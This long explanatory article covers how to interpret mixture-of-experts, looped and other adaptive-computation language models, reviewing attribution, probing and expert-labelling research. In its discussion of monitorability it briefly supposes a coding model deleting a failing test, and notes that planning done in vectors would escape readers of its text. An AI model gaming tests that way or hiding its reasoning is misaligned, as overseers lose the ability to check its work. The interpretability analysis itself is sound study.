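# Explaining the reasoning of language models whose computation changes with the input

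## Which parts of the computation change with the input

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one small piece at a time. From the text so far, it computes a probability for each possible next piece. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Nearly all current models are based on the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. In an ordinary transformer, every piece of text goes through the same layers once, in the same order.

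Many language models released in 2025 and 2026 compute differently from a standard transformer. Some run only a few per cent of the network for each piece of text. Some send the text through the same layers two or four times. Others keep a compressed running memory instead of a full record of the earlier text, and many write out reasoning before they answer. A design uses *adaptive computation* if the input determines which parts of the network run, or how many times they run.

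The difference matters for explaining why a model gave a particular answer. Interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's outputs from its internals, developed around ordinary transformers. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) names the transformer as the field's primary subject of study and lists transfer to other designs among the open problems.

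### An ordinary forward pass

A tokenizer first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. "The capital of Germany is" becomes about five tokens. According to the Kimi model card, the list has about 160,000 tokens for Kimi K3, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026. The network looks up a vector for each token, which is a long row of numbers (7,168 in Kimi K3), and from then on it works only with vectors.

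A *layer* is one round of revision to those vectors, and the vector that a layer passes to the next is the token's *hidden state*. Each layer has two parts. *Attention* moves information between positions. For every token it computes a query, and it compares that query with a key from each token up to that point. The better the match, the larger the share of the other token's value vector that it copies across. The weight that position $t$ gives to position $t'$ is

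$$A_{t,t'} = \mathrm{softmax}_{t'}\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_{t'}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and the softmax makes the weights add up to one. A layer makes many such comparisons side by side, in separate attention heads (96 in Kimi K3). The other part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small network of its own), works on each position alone. On the evidence that Barez and colleagues review, attention mainly routes and combines information, while MLPs often transform it and supply stored facts. So "Germany" can influence the guess after "is" only because some attention head carries it there.

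Both parts add to the hidden state and leave what was there in place. Writing $h_\ell$ for the hidden state after layer $\ell$, and leaving out some rescaling steps:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The final state is therefore the starting vector plus everything each layer added. Researchers call this running sum the *residual stream*. As *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) argues, it is the only channel between components in a standard transformer, so a late layer can use an early layer's output only through it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the last position by an output matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. This whole computation is one *forward pass*, and it yields one new token.

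"Fixed computation" means only that the model performs the same list of operations on every input. The numbers those operations produce still change with the input. For example, the attention weights for a question about Germany differ from those for a question about tax law.

Information moves up through the layers and across to later tokens, but never back down. For example, attention in layer 40 reads what layer 39 produced at earlier positions. The last layer's result can reach the first layer only as the token the software picked, which is fed in on the next pass.

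### Five departures

The MLP is the part that most commonly changes with the input. A *mixture of experts* replaces it with many sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. A small function called the *expert router* picks them by score. In Kimi K3, 92 of the 93 layers use a mixture of experts. Each of these layers has 896 experts, of which the router picks 16, plus two shared experts that run for every token. The router picks separately for each token in each layer, and there are roughly $7 \times 10^{33}$ possible sets of 16 experts per layer. The model uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, which is under 4%.

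Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, are mainstream. SemiAnalysis' *Model Architectures*, a catalogue of the models that the research firm benchmarks, lists Meta's Muse Spark 1.3/Open with 42 billion active parameters out of 816 billion and DeepSeek V4 Pro with 49 billion out of 1.6 trillion. ByteByteGo's newsletter article *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape* claims that every major open-weight model at the frontier in 2025 and 2026 is a mixture of experts. That depends on which models count as major, but most of the big releases do use this design.

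Depth can vary too. A *looped model* applies the same block of layers several times per token, which buys more computation without more weights to store. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model from July 2026. It has 22 layers and runs the whole stack twice, so a token goes through 44 layer applications. The count is two for every token, however, so strictly speaking the input decides nothing. It does decide in Mixture-of-Recursions, a research design from 2025, where a router sends each token through the shared layers one, two or three times and a token that leaves early skips the rest. ByteDance's Ouro sits awkwardly in between. It has a learned *halting rule*, which determines when a token has had enough passes, but the released code appears to compute all four passes anyway and only then select an output.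 Fixed looping has reached released models, then, at least small ones, while loop counts that really vary by token are still mostly research. (Press reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped model have no official confirmation.)

In *latent reasoning*, a model carries intermediate steps forward as vectors without first turning them into text. This lets information pass from the model's last layers back to its first, which an ordinary transformer doesn't allow. Raschka describes a research design from August 2026, the Full-bandwidth transformer, in which each new pass starts from a blend of the vector of the token just picked and the last hidden state of the previous pass, mixed by a learned gate. With a base model of one billion parameters, this shortened the written reasoning on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, while accuracy held or improved. The shortening vanished after instruction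 tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, so the laboratory result is fragile and the approach is still far from use in everyday models.

Models use recurrent layers for a more practical reason, to save memory and computation on long inputs. An attention layer keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens and compares each new token with them, so it needs more of both as the input grows. A recurrent layer instead keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it at every token. *Jamba* (Lieber, Lenz and colleagues, 2024) describes an early large model with one attention layer for every seven recurrent ones. At 256,000 tokens of input, its keys and values took up 4 GB, compared with 32 GB for Mixtral, an attention-only model with a similar number of parameters. Kimi K3 has 69 recurrent layers, which Moonshot calls Kimi Delta Attention, and 24 ordinary attention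 layers. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, from November 2026, keeps the 69 recurrent layers and changes only the kind of attention in the other 24 (Raschka, 2026, *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*).

In a model with recurrent layers, every token still passes through every layer, but how much earlier information the model retains depends on the input. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains that learned gates in Kimi's recurrent layers let some parts of the memory fade faster than others. Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues (2026) conclude in their review, *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling*, that attention keeps an advantage on tasks that depend on exact retrieval. Developers use recurrent layers despite this disadvantage, and Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* names the Qwen, Kimi, Granite and Nemotron families as examples.

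The last part of the computation that changes with the input is outside the layers. A *reasoning model* writes a *chain of thought*, intermediate steps in ordinary text, before its answer. In Raschka's example, a model is asked for two numbers with sum 10 and product 21. It tries 5 and 5, finds that the product is 25, then goes back and tries 3 and 7. Each written token requires another forward pass and becomes input to later passes, so a hard question can receive far more computation than an easy one even if the network is ordinary. Kimi K3 always writes such reasoning, and the user sets the effort to low, high or max.

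In other systems, a *model router*, a component outside the network, sends the whole query to one of several models or modes. *Adaptive Computation in the LLM Era* (2026), a survey that counts such routing as adaptive computation, reports that deployed systems increasingly allocate computation query by query. The product name may then be a poor guide to which network answered. For example, Moonshot's notes on its own benchmark runs report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 "hit fallbacks" on 35% of the tasks in one coding test, and a leaderboard that Moonshot cites marks 40% of that model's tasks as downgraded. A different model or mode presumably handled those tasks, though the notes do not define "fallbacks" or "downgraded".

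"Hybrid" causes trouble in this area because it has two established meanings. A *hybrid architecture* combines attention layers with recurrent layers. A *hybrid reasoning model* is one model that can either answer at once or reason in writing first. Kimi K3 has a hybrid architecture and is not a hybrid reasoning model, since its written reasoning is always on. (SemiAnalysis adds to the confusion by labelling DeepSeek V4 Pro "hybrid" because it mixes two kinds of sparse attention, with no recurrence implied.)

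### The standard tools and what they take as fixed

Researchers have a few standard methods for explaining a model from its hidden states and weights. Each has known limits on an ordinary transformer, and each also relies at some point on the model performing the same list of operations for every input.

*Vocabulary projection*, also known as the logit lens, takes the hidden state from a middle layer and applies the model's output step to it at once, as if no layers remained. In the notation of *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), it computes

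$$\mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)\,W_U)$$

where LN is a rescaling step and $W_U$ the output matrix. Suppose that "Berlin" already tops the list at layer 60 of 90. Then the answer was probably available by that point. The projection does not reveal how the model arrived at it, and it can miss anything in the hidden state that is not a candidate for the next word. It treats each middle state as a draft of the final one, and it treats "layer 60" as the same stage of the work for every token. In a looped model, layer 10 on the first pass and layer 10 on the second are different stages with identical weights.

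Direct logit attribution, which is closely related to the projection, splits the final score into one contribution per layer. This works because the hidden state is a plain sum. According to its launch announcement (Kimi, 2026), Kimi K3's layers retrieve earlier results selectively "rather than accumulating them uniformly", so a split by layer would also have to track those selections.

A *linear probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states to predict some property, such as whether a sentence is false or whether a request is harmful. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the model uses it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) warns that a probe may extract information in a way unrelated to the model's own computation. Probes are attractive for monitoring because they take little compute,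 but anyone who trains one on a layer assumes that the layer will produce the same kind of output for new inputs. In a mixture-of-experts model, the training examples may have used one group of experts and the new input another. The probe might still work, but researchers have to check.

*Sparse autoencoders* respond to a different difficulty. Single neurons often react to several unrelated concepts, possibly because the network packs more concepts into a hidden state than the state has dimensions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few active items from a large dictionary:

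$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is a direction, called a feature, and $\alpha_i$ is its strength on this input. Many features match something a person can name. Barez and colleagues caution that many may also be non-causal or illusory, so a feature's label is a hypothesis about the model until someone tests it by intervening on the feature. Researchers build the dictionary from states collected at one place in the network and assume that later states at that place will resemble them. Looping weakens this assumption too, because the same place produces states from several passes.

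*Activation patching* tests whether a component causally affects the model's answer. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains it with prompts about capitals. Researchers run one prompt and save the activations. They then run an alternative, "The capital of Germany is", first unchanged and then with one component's output replaced by the saved value. If the replacement shifts the answer towards that of the saved run, the component carried information that mattered, at least for this pair of prompts. A null result is harder to interpret, because other components can compensate for the one the researchers changed.

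The swap requires a counterpart in both runs. If a given expert ran on the first prompt and not on the second, there is nothing to exchange. Patching something earlier in the network can also change which experts the later layers choose, and then the measured effect combines a changed value with a changed route. (A *route* is the record of which experts, layers and repetitions a token went through.)

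*Input attribution* assigns each input token a share of responsibility for the output, often using gradients, which measure how much the output would change if the input changed slightly. It scales well and is useful for a first look, but it does not show how the model gets from input to output. Different methods can disagree about the same prediction, and Barez and colleagues cite work in which some attribution maps barely responded to changes in the model's parameters. Gradients also describe only small changes along the path the model took. If a router keeps the top 16 experts, the computation changes abruptly when the 16th and 17th swap ranks, and an ordinary gradient does not capture that change.

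Researchers assemble such findings into a *circuit*, a subgraph of the model's components and the flow of information between them, to explain a behaviour. Most current methods for finding circuits explain the choice of one token at a time, so a page of written reasoning is already hard to explain with them. Barez and colleagues define a circuit "for a fixed model computation". A circuit for a single query can meet this condition if someone recorded the route. But a circuit for a capability, such as comparing two numbers, covers a whole dataset of queries and assumes that they share one graph. The design of a model that picks 16 of 896 experts anew in each of 92 layers doesn't guarantee that they do.

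## What it takes to explain an output when the path varies

If researchers record the route a query takes through the model, they can draw a circuit for that query. Whether the circuit explains the answer depends on what counts as an explanation, and researchers use the terms loosely. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably and lists half a dozen other names that papers give to the same property.

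### Four properties that come apart

A model is *interpretable* if people can understand what its internal parts compute and how those parts combine. *Explaining* an output means naming what caused it. A model is *monitorable* to the extent that an observer can predict or detect its behaviour from its written reasoning and actions. It is *auditable* if an outsider can use records and reruns to check claims about what it did.

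A credit model that consists of ten written rules is interpretable, but nobody can audit a refusal from last March if the bank kept neither the applications nor the old versions of the rules. Conversely, if a bank stored every input, weight and random number of a model with a trillion parameters, an outsider could reproduce any decision exactly without understanding how the model reached it.

Monitoring a model doesn't require understanding its computation. Suppose a coding model writes that it will delete a failing test, and then deletes it. Anyone who reads the text gets a warning, even if they know nothing about the weights. If the model had planned the deletion in vectors instead of text, the reader would have had no warning, although an auditor with good records could still establish afterwards what happened.

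A researcher can also roughly explain one output of an opaque model without learning how the network works. If removing a certain sentence from the prompt always flips the answer, and restoring it flips the answer back, then that sentence was a cause.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it accurately reflects the process behind the prediction. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge relies on a false account of how the model reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg think this may be the worst case.

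They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human opinions of an explanation, because people who could tell whether it matched the model wouldn't need it. They also expect that no explanation will be perfectly faithful, because an explanation is an approximation that loses information and so will be wrong for some inputs. They therefore want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness and to say when a method is faithful enough for a given use.

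A counterfactual test measures faithfulness without relying on human opinion. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023) introduced one for explanations that a model writes in ordinary language, and *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) describes the steps. The experimenters insert a random adjective before a noun in the input, or a random adverb before a verb. If the prediction changes, the inserted word influenced it, so they check whether the model's explanation for the altered input mentions that word. If it doesn't, they count the explanation as unfaithful.

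A failure on this test is more informative than a pass. An explanation that repeats most of the input will also mention the inserted word, and inserting adjectives can't expose false claims about other parts of the input. In *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022) instead derive a new test case from the explanation's logic and check whether the model's prediction agrees with that logic.

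A variant in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) keeps the input unchanged. The model edits its own explanation until it supports a different answer, then answers again in a new session with the edited explanation in the prompt. If the new answer follows the edit, the original explanation counts as faithful. This test seems too generous, because it shows that an explanation in the prompt can change the model's answer, but the original answer may have had a different cause.

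*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) proposes a more general standard. An explanation implies predictions about how the model would behave if its prompt or internals were changed. Researchers make some of those changes and credit the explanation in proportion to how many of the predictions are correct. For example, "expert 212 supplied the date" implies that replacing expert 212 should change the date.

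### Why this route, and what the route computed

Take a model with one input, one router and two experts. The router sends $x$ to expert A if it is below 3 and to expert B otherwise:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} 2x & \text{if } x < 3 \quad \text{(expert A)} \\ -x & \text{if } x \ge 3 \quad \text{(expert B)} \end{cases}$$

At $x = 2.9$ the output is 5.8 and the gradient is 2. An attribution that holds the route fixed therefore predicts $5.8 + 2 \times 0.2 = 6.2$ at $x = 3.1$, but the true output there is $-3.1$.

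Expert A would return 6.2 for 3.1, but the model would not, because it no longer uses A for that input. An explanation of the output 5.8 therefore has to include both steps. The router chose A because 2.9 is below 3, and A then doubled the input. Someone who knows only that A doubles its input will predict the output correctly as long as the input stays below 3, but will be badly wrong just above it.

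A common test of explanations can also fail when the path varies. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many papers assume a model reasons similarly whenever it makes similar decisions on similar inputs. On that assumption, a method that explains two such cases differently is unfaithful. But suppose expert B in the example returned $x + 3$ instead. The outputs at 2.9 and 3.1 would be 5.8 and 6.1, which are close, but the first comes from doubling and the second from adding three. Faithful explanations of the two outputs would have to differ, so the test would wrongly reject them.

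In an actual mixture-of-experts layer the output is a weighted sum over the chosen experts:

$$y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}(x)} g_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

Here $\mathcal{T}(x)$ is the set of chosen experts, $g_i$ the weight of expert $i$ and $E_i$ its output. Gradients can track smooth changes in the weights and expert outputs as $x$ varies, but not the replacement of one expert in the set by another. At the point where expert $b$ replaces expert $a$, their router scores are equal, so they have the same weight $g$ and the layer's output jumps by $g\,(E_b - E_a)$. The jump is small if the two experts have nearly the same output or if $g$ is small. Even a small jump may change which experts later routers select.

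The route an input takes through the experts and the computation inside them don't determine each other. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) tests whether routing alone explains which neurons matter in each subject domain. If it did, the overlap between two domains' important neurons would reach a bound that can be calculated. The measured overlap stayed well below that bound in all 24 configurations, so the computation inside the experts also varies with the domain.

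Some analyses that compare inputs work only if the inputs take the same route through the model. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compares pairs of inputs and splits the difference inside the MLP into two factors. If the two inputs go to different experts in a mixture-of-experts model, the split is undefined. The coarser analysis by whole layers still works, because the mixture still adds a single output to the hidden state.

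Researchers can partly explain why a router chose a given expert. A typical router scores each expert by taking the dot product of the hidden state $x$ and that expert's row of weights, so the margin between experts $a$ and $b$ is $(w_a - w_b) \cdot x$. Because the hidden state is a running sum, researchers can divide this margin among the components that added to it. In *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply this division recursively. They found that components can promote or inhibit experts in later layers, both nearby and distant, in patterns that differ between models.

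In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) try to explain routing in words. They find the sparse-autoencoder features that best predict when an expert runs, have a language model summarise them, and score the summary by how well a language model can use it to predict the expert's activity. The mean score for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was 0.49, compared with 0.30 for descriptions based on which tokens an expert receives. The summaries are better but still miss much of the routing, partly because one expert tends to serve many unrelated features. The score also measures only prediction, since nobody altered the features to test whether the expert's activity changed as the summary would predict.

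### Attribution through discrete choices

*Integrated Gradients* is a popular attribution method that adds up gradients along a straight path from a neutral baseline to the input, instead of using the gradient at one point. For a smooth function, the scores sum to the whole change in output, a property called completeness. In the toy model, on the path from 0 to 3.1, the gradient is 2 over the first three units and $-1$ over the last tenth, which gives a total of 5.9. The output changes by $-3.1$ because it also drops by 9 at the router's threshold, and the gradients don't include that jump.

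Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, measured this gap on OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open mixture-of-experts model. When the routers chose experts afresh at every point of the path, the median unexplained share of the output change was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200, so extra steps did not reliably help. When the routers kept the experts they had chosen for the real input, and only the weights on those experts could vary, the median share fell from 37% at 50 steps to 17% at 200. Keeping the experts fixed gave a smaller gap on all 60 questions at 50 steps and on 57 at 200.

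Freezing does not solve the problem, however. In the toy model, a path with expert B held fixed gives exactly $-3.1$, and the sum is perfect. The explanation has become "the model negated the input", with no trace of the threshold that made the difference between $-3.1$ and 6.2. Nguyen draws the sensible conclusion that an attribution has to state what it held fixed. (He also found that incomplete scores can be useful. With routing recomputed, the ranking of tokens beat random rankings on 91% of targets when he removed the top-ranked tokens first.)

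*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that the attribution graphs researchers draw for ordinary transformers already freeze the attention patterns at their values for one prompt. Attention weights change smoothly, so such a graph may remain roughly right for slightly different prompts, but a frozen set of experts can be wrong as soon as one router score overtakes another.

Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019) developed *Generalized Integrated Gradients* for credit scoring, where lenders combine neural networks with decision trees. The method integrates gradients over the smooth stretches, measures each jump and assigns the jump to the variable that crossed its threshold. In the toy model it would correctly return $5.9 - 9 = -3.1$. But the proof covers only boundaries perpendicular to an input axis, such as "income below 30,000". A router's boundary depends on thousands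 of numbers in the hidden state at once, each of which depends on the whole prompt, so a jump there can't be assigned to a single variable. Merrill and colleagues also note that different ways of smoothing a jump can distribute the credit differently.

The most direct study of language models is Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*. They replaced active experts in up to three layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B and tried to predict how the score gap between two candidate answers would move. The change along a path from the original computation ($t=0$) to the edited one ($t=1$) is

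$$f(1) - f(0) = \int_0^1 f'(t)\,dt + \sum_j \left[f(\tau_j^+) - f(\tau_j^-)\right]$$

where the $\tau_j$ are the points at which a router switches experts. Between 2.9 and 3.1 in the toy model, the integral is 0.1 and the jump $-9$, for a total of $-8.9$. Sampling more derivatives improves only the integral. On Qwen, going from five samples to twenty changed the average error from 0.05692 to 0.05691.

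When Xu and colleagues forced the later layers to keep their original experts, the error of the derivative method on Qwen fell from 0.0553 to 0.000249, while the replacements retained 91% of their average effect. Expert switching was clearly what the derivatives missed. (It does not follow that routing carries only 9% of the effect, since the two conditions measure different things.)

The paper's own predictor estimates the extra effect of letting later layers switch and adds it to a derivative estimate. This reduced the error by 60–63% on Qwen and by 22–47% on Gemma. On Qwen, it also identified 79% of the five most influential expert combinations, up from 63%. However, the predictor currently takes more computation than running the edited model, which gives the true effect. The gains were smaller in earlier measurements at the lower numerical precision BF16, and the experiments cover one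 token of a multiple-choice answer.

Other work is at an earlier stage. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, argue that attribution methods for ordinary models miss the interaction between routers and experts, and they propose an algorithm that covers both. They tested it only on models in the 7-billion-parameter class with static routing. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports a few attribution graphs for mixture-of-experts models. In some layers, pruning removed every node belonging to a routed expert. The paper leaves open whether those experts mattered little there or the graphs are the wrong tool.

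### A log no one can read and a reason that caused nothing

A complete log of the route would be accurate, but it wouldn't explain the output, because a reader couldn't work out from it what would have changed the answer. For Kimi K3, the log would list 16 experts in each of 92 layers, which is 1,472 choices per token, or about 1.5 million for an answer of a thousand tokens. An auditor could still use it to refute a false claim about which experts ran.

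A better log does not remove the difficulty. Javat and Kazakov (2026), in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, trained small models whose routers read an extra memory of 128 numbers. Each layer adds a recorded change $\Delta s_\ell$ to the memory, so its contribution to the margin between experts $a$ and $b$ at a later layer $L$ is an exact sum:

$$m_L^{a,b} = \sum_{\ell < L} (w_a - w_b)^\top \Delta s_\ell$$

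The routers relied on the memory. Removing its contribution changed the chosen pair of experts in 88% of decisions in one model family and 70% in the other. But the entries with the largest contributions did not always have the largest effect when the researchers deleted them and reran the model. In one training run per family, the rank correlation between contribution and measured effect was 0.37 for one family and 0.82 for the other. A score that also used gradients reached 0.77 and 0.89. The ledger also leaves out everything that reaches the router through the ordinary hidden state, and Javat and Kazakov say it is not a complete causal explanation.

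The same caution applies to *Multi-Resolution Attribution from Adaptive Routing State* (2026), which assigns credit directly from the routing records a system already keeps. The paper describes this method as a complement to counterfactual attribution, which seems right because a record of past choices doesn't show how the alternatives would have turned out.

The opposite case is a fluent reason that had no part in producing the output. Suppose the judge reads that the defendant's score is high because of three earlier convictions. An expert witness deletes the convictions from the input and the score doesn't change, then changes the postcode and it drops. The explanation was readable and relevant but false about the model. One common source of such explanations, which Jacovi and Goldberg describe, is a separate text generator trained on explanations that people wrote. The generator learns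 to produce reasons that sound good, but its training doesn't tie them to the model's computation.

Text generated from a model's own activations can also fail to explain its output. A natural language autoencoder has one component that turns an activation into text and another that rebuilds the activation from the text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that accurate rebuilding does not guarantee a meaningful description. The two components could develop a private code in which ordinary words stand for arbitrary directions. Even a readable description that identifies the right activation does not show how that activation affected the answer, which takes an intervention to find out.

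An unfaithful explanation can still be useful for monitoring. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, even though the highlights never showed how the model reached its answer.

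## Whether the chosen experts explain the answer

The expert numbers in a route log would come close to explaining an answer if each expert had a job that people could name, such as closing LaTeX brackets. Without a known job, the fact that expert 17 ran explains nothing. In 2026 several groups looked for such jobs. One found accurate labels for most of the experts it examined, another found that single experts respond to mixtures of unrelated things, and a third proposed looking at sequences of experts instead. The groups measured different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

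### How a router picks experts

With the experts' rows of weights stacked into a matrix $R$, the router computes all the scores at once, keeps the $k$ highest and turns them into weights. Take a hidden state of only three numbers, $h = (1, 2, 5)$, and three experts:

$$R\,h = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \\ 5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \\ 1.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

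With $k = 2$, experts 2 and 3 run and expert 1 does not. A softmax over the two winning scores gives the weights

$$g_2 = \frac{e^{2}}{e^{2} + e^{1.5}} \approx 0.62, \qquad g_3 = \frac{e^{1.5}}{e^{2} + e^{1.5}} \approx 0.38$$

and the layer adds $0.62\,E_2(h) + 0.38\,E_3(h)$ to the hidden state. Some models apply the softmax to all the scores before they drop the losers. The weights are then about 0.51 and 0.31, and the layer's output is smaller unless the model scales them back up to a sum of one.

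Now suppose the 5 becomes −100. Every row of the matrix has a zero in the third position, so the scores stay at 1, 2 and 1.5 and the same experts run with the same weights. But the experts receive the whole vector. If expert 2 multiplies the third number by ten, the layer's output changes enormously. (Most models rescale the vector first, so a huge third number would shrink the other two. That evens out the weights here but leaves the ranking alone.)

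### What the router reads and what it ignores

In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) split each hidden state in real models this way, into a part in the space spanned by the router's rows and a part at right angles to that space. In the example, these are $(1, 2, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 5)$. The second part cannot affect that router's scores, because its dot product with each of the router's rows is zero.

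Most of the hidden state has no effect on the router's scores. In gpt-oss-20b, the hidden state has 2,880 numbers and each layer has 32 experts, so the scores in a layer depend on at most 32 directions, about 1% of them. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they depend on at most 128 out of 2,048. The choice of experts depends on even less, because the softmax uses only the differences between scores. For example, the hidden state $(11, 12, 5)$ gets the scores 11, 12 and 11.5, which differ from each other by the same amounts as before, so the experts and their weights are the same.

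Ye and colleagues trained probes on both parts in six models with 7 to 106 billion parameters. Probes on the visible part correctly predicted the top-ranked expert about 99% of the time. Probes on the invisible part did so about 67% of the time, although that part had no influence on the choice. The two parts are correlated, as they would be in the example if inputs with a large third number usually had a large second number too. A researcher who knew only the 67% figure might easily have concluded that the invisible features caused the routing.

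Information about the text's language and the token's identity and position was mostly in the invisible part, especially in the middle layers. Ye and colleagues think this is why earlier studies found only weak links between such features and the choice of expert. That seems plausible, though some of the difference arises because the invisible part has 2,848 directions and the visible part has only 32, so the invisible part can hold more information.

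They also found that the visible part changes a lot from one layer to the next while the invisible part stays similar. They interpret this as a rotating control signal that the experts in each layer prepare for the next. The measurement doesn't fully support this interpretation, because every layer has its own router matrix. If the next router reads the third number, the 5 becomes visible there even if no expert changed it. So successive routers clearly read different directions, but the experts need not have put the information there.

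### Labels for single experts

Researchers call a neuron or an expert *monosemantic* if it responds to one concept and *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated ones. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue in *The Expert Strikes Back* that experts are close enough to monosemantic to be labeled in plain language.

They started with the neurons inside the experts. For 58 concepts, such as verbs, LaTeX superscripts and function calls in code, they trained classifiers that used between 1 and 64 neurons from one component. If a single neuron is enough, the model probably has a neuron for that concept. Classifiers using one neuron often came close to the best possible score in six mixture-of-experts models, but usually did not in six ordinary models. OLMoE-1B-7B even beat the ordinary OLMo-7B, which uses about seven times as many parameters per token. Single neurons matched concepts best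 in the models with the sparsest routing, meaning those that run the smallest share of their experts. Mixtral, which runs 2 of 8, did noticeably worse than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of 128.

The set-up favours the mixtures somewhat. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues took the best expert in the whole model, and OLMoE has 1,024 experts with about a million neurons in total, against roughly 350,000 neurons in OLMo-7B. They also tested each expert only on tokens that its router had sent to it, and they acknowledge that these tokens were therefore already partly sorted. Some of the gap may come from a larger search on easier data.

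The labels came from a second experiment, on OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. Herbst and colleagues ran two million tokens of varied text through each model in snippets of 32 tokens. For every expert they examined, they ranked the snippets by the expert's largest contribution to the hidden state,

$$\max_{x \in s}\; g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x)\rVert$$

and kept the top 40. A language model read 20 of these, along with the words that the expert promoted most under vocabulary projection, and wrote a one-sentence label. A second language-model call then used the label to tell ten more of the top snippets from ten that belonged to other experts in the same layer. They scored it with F1, which is 1 if every answer is right and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. Most experts scored above 0.8, and those in Qwen3 frequently above 0.9.

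Many of the labels describe a small operation rather than a subject. One expert in layer 15 of OLMoE closes LaTeX environments, and another in layer 1 continues chemical word parts such as the "amine" in "glutamine". An expert in Qwen3 handles the provinces, counties and districts of Iran. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than subjects, and that they do more than sort tokens.

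They support this with a count of which words each expert promotes, compared with the average of its layer. The deviation from the average was largest when they divided the vocabulary into 5,000 clusters and smaller with ten. This is weak evidence that the experts perform narrow tasks, because finer categories tend to raise such a measure whatever the experts do. The sharp rise in the late layers is stronger evidence because it appears with the number of clusters held fixed.

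The finding that labels are more reliable where routing is sparser may well hold, but it is based on only three models, which is too few to settle it. The models also differ in size, training data and expert width.

The label for one expert in layer 11 of OLMoE was too narrow. It described completing common abbreviations, because 11 of the 20 snippets contained "i.e.", but the expert also ran on the beginnings of "Answers" and "jungle", on file paths and on web addresses. Every test case that fitted the label was a true case for that expert, but the label covered only 30% of the expert's test cases.

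### Unrelated features in one expert

Lasy and colleagues, whose RouterInterp method describes experts through sparse-autoencoder features, think experts like this one are normal. One expert they studied runs for C preprocessor directives and for herbs and spices, and another runs for medical conditions and electronic components. They call this *superposed specialisation*, meaning that an expert specialises in a collection of narrow features that don't belong to a single subject.

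They give two reasons to expect this. The first is that topics that rarely occur together, such as C code and cooking, can share an expert without interfering with each other. The second is load balancing, a training penalty that makes routers spread tokens evenly over the experts. If a training batch covers only a few subjects, the router has to distribute each subject over many experts. The second reason holds only for small batches, so it may not apply to OLMoE, which was trained on batches of four million tokens.

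To test whether each expert has one subject, Lasy and colleagues took the 20 features that best predicted each expert and sorted descriptions of the features into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert's features fell into 11.3 groups on average in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b, and 10.8 in OLMoE. They would all fall into one group if the expert had one subject, and into 16.6 groups on average if they were assigned at random.

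One group per expert is too strict a standard, however. Both models run an eighth of their experts for each token, so the average expert handles an eighth of all tokens. If the 50 groups were equally common, the average expert would handle about six of them even with perfectly tidy routing. On this rough count, the measured values lie about halfway between tidy and random routing, so the experts are clearly mixed but not arbitrary.

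Lasy and colleagues predicted the routing in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b with a mean F1 of 0.28 from each token's strongest feature alone, and 0.79 from all 128 active features. They also ran ten million tokens from 16 sources, including GitHub and ArXiv, through the model. A few experts received far more of their tokens from one source than its share of the corpus would predict, but for most pairs of expert and source, the two shares were close.

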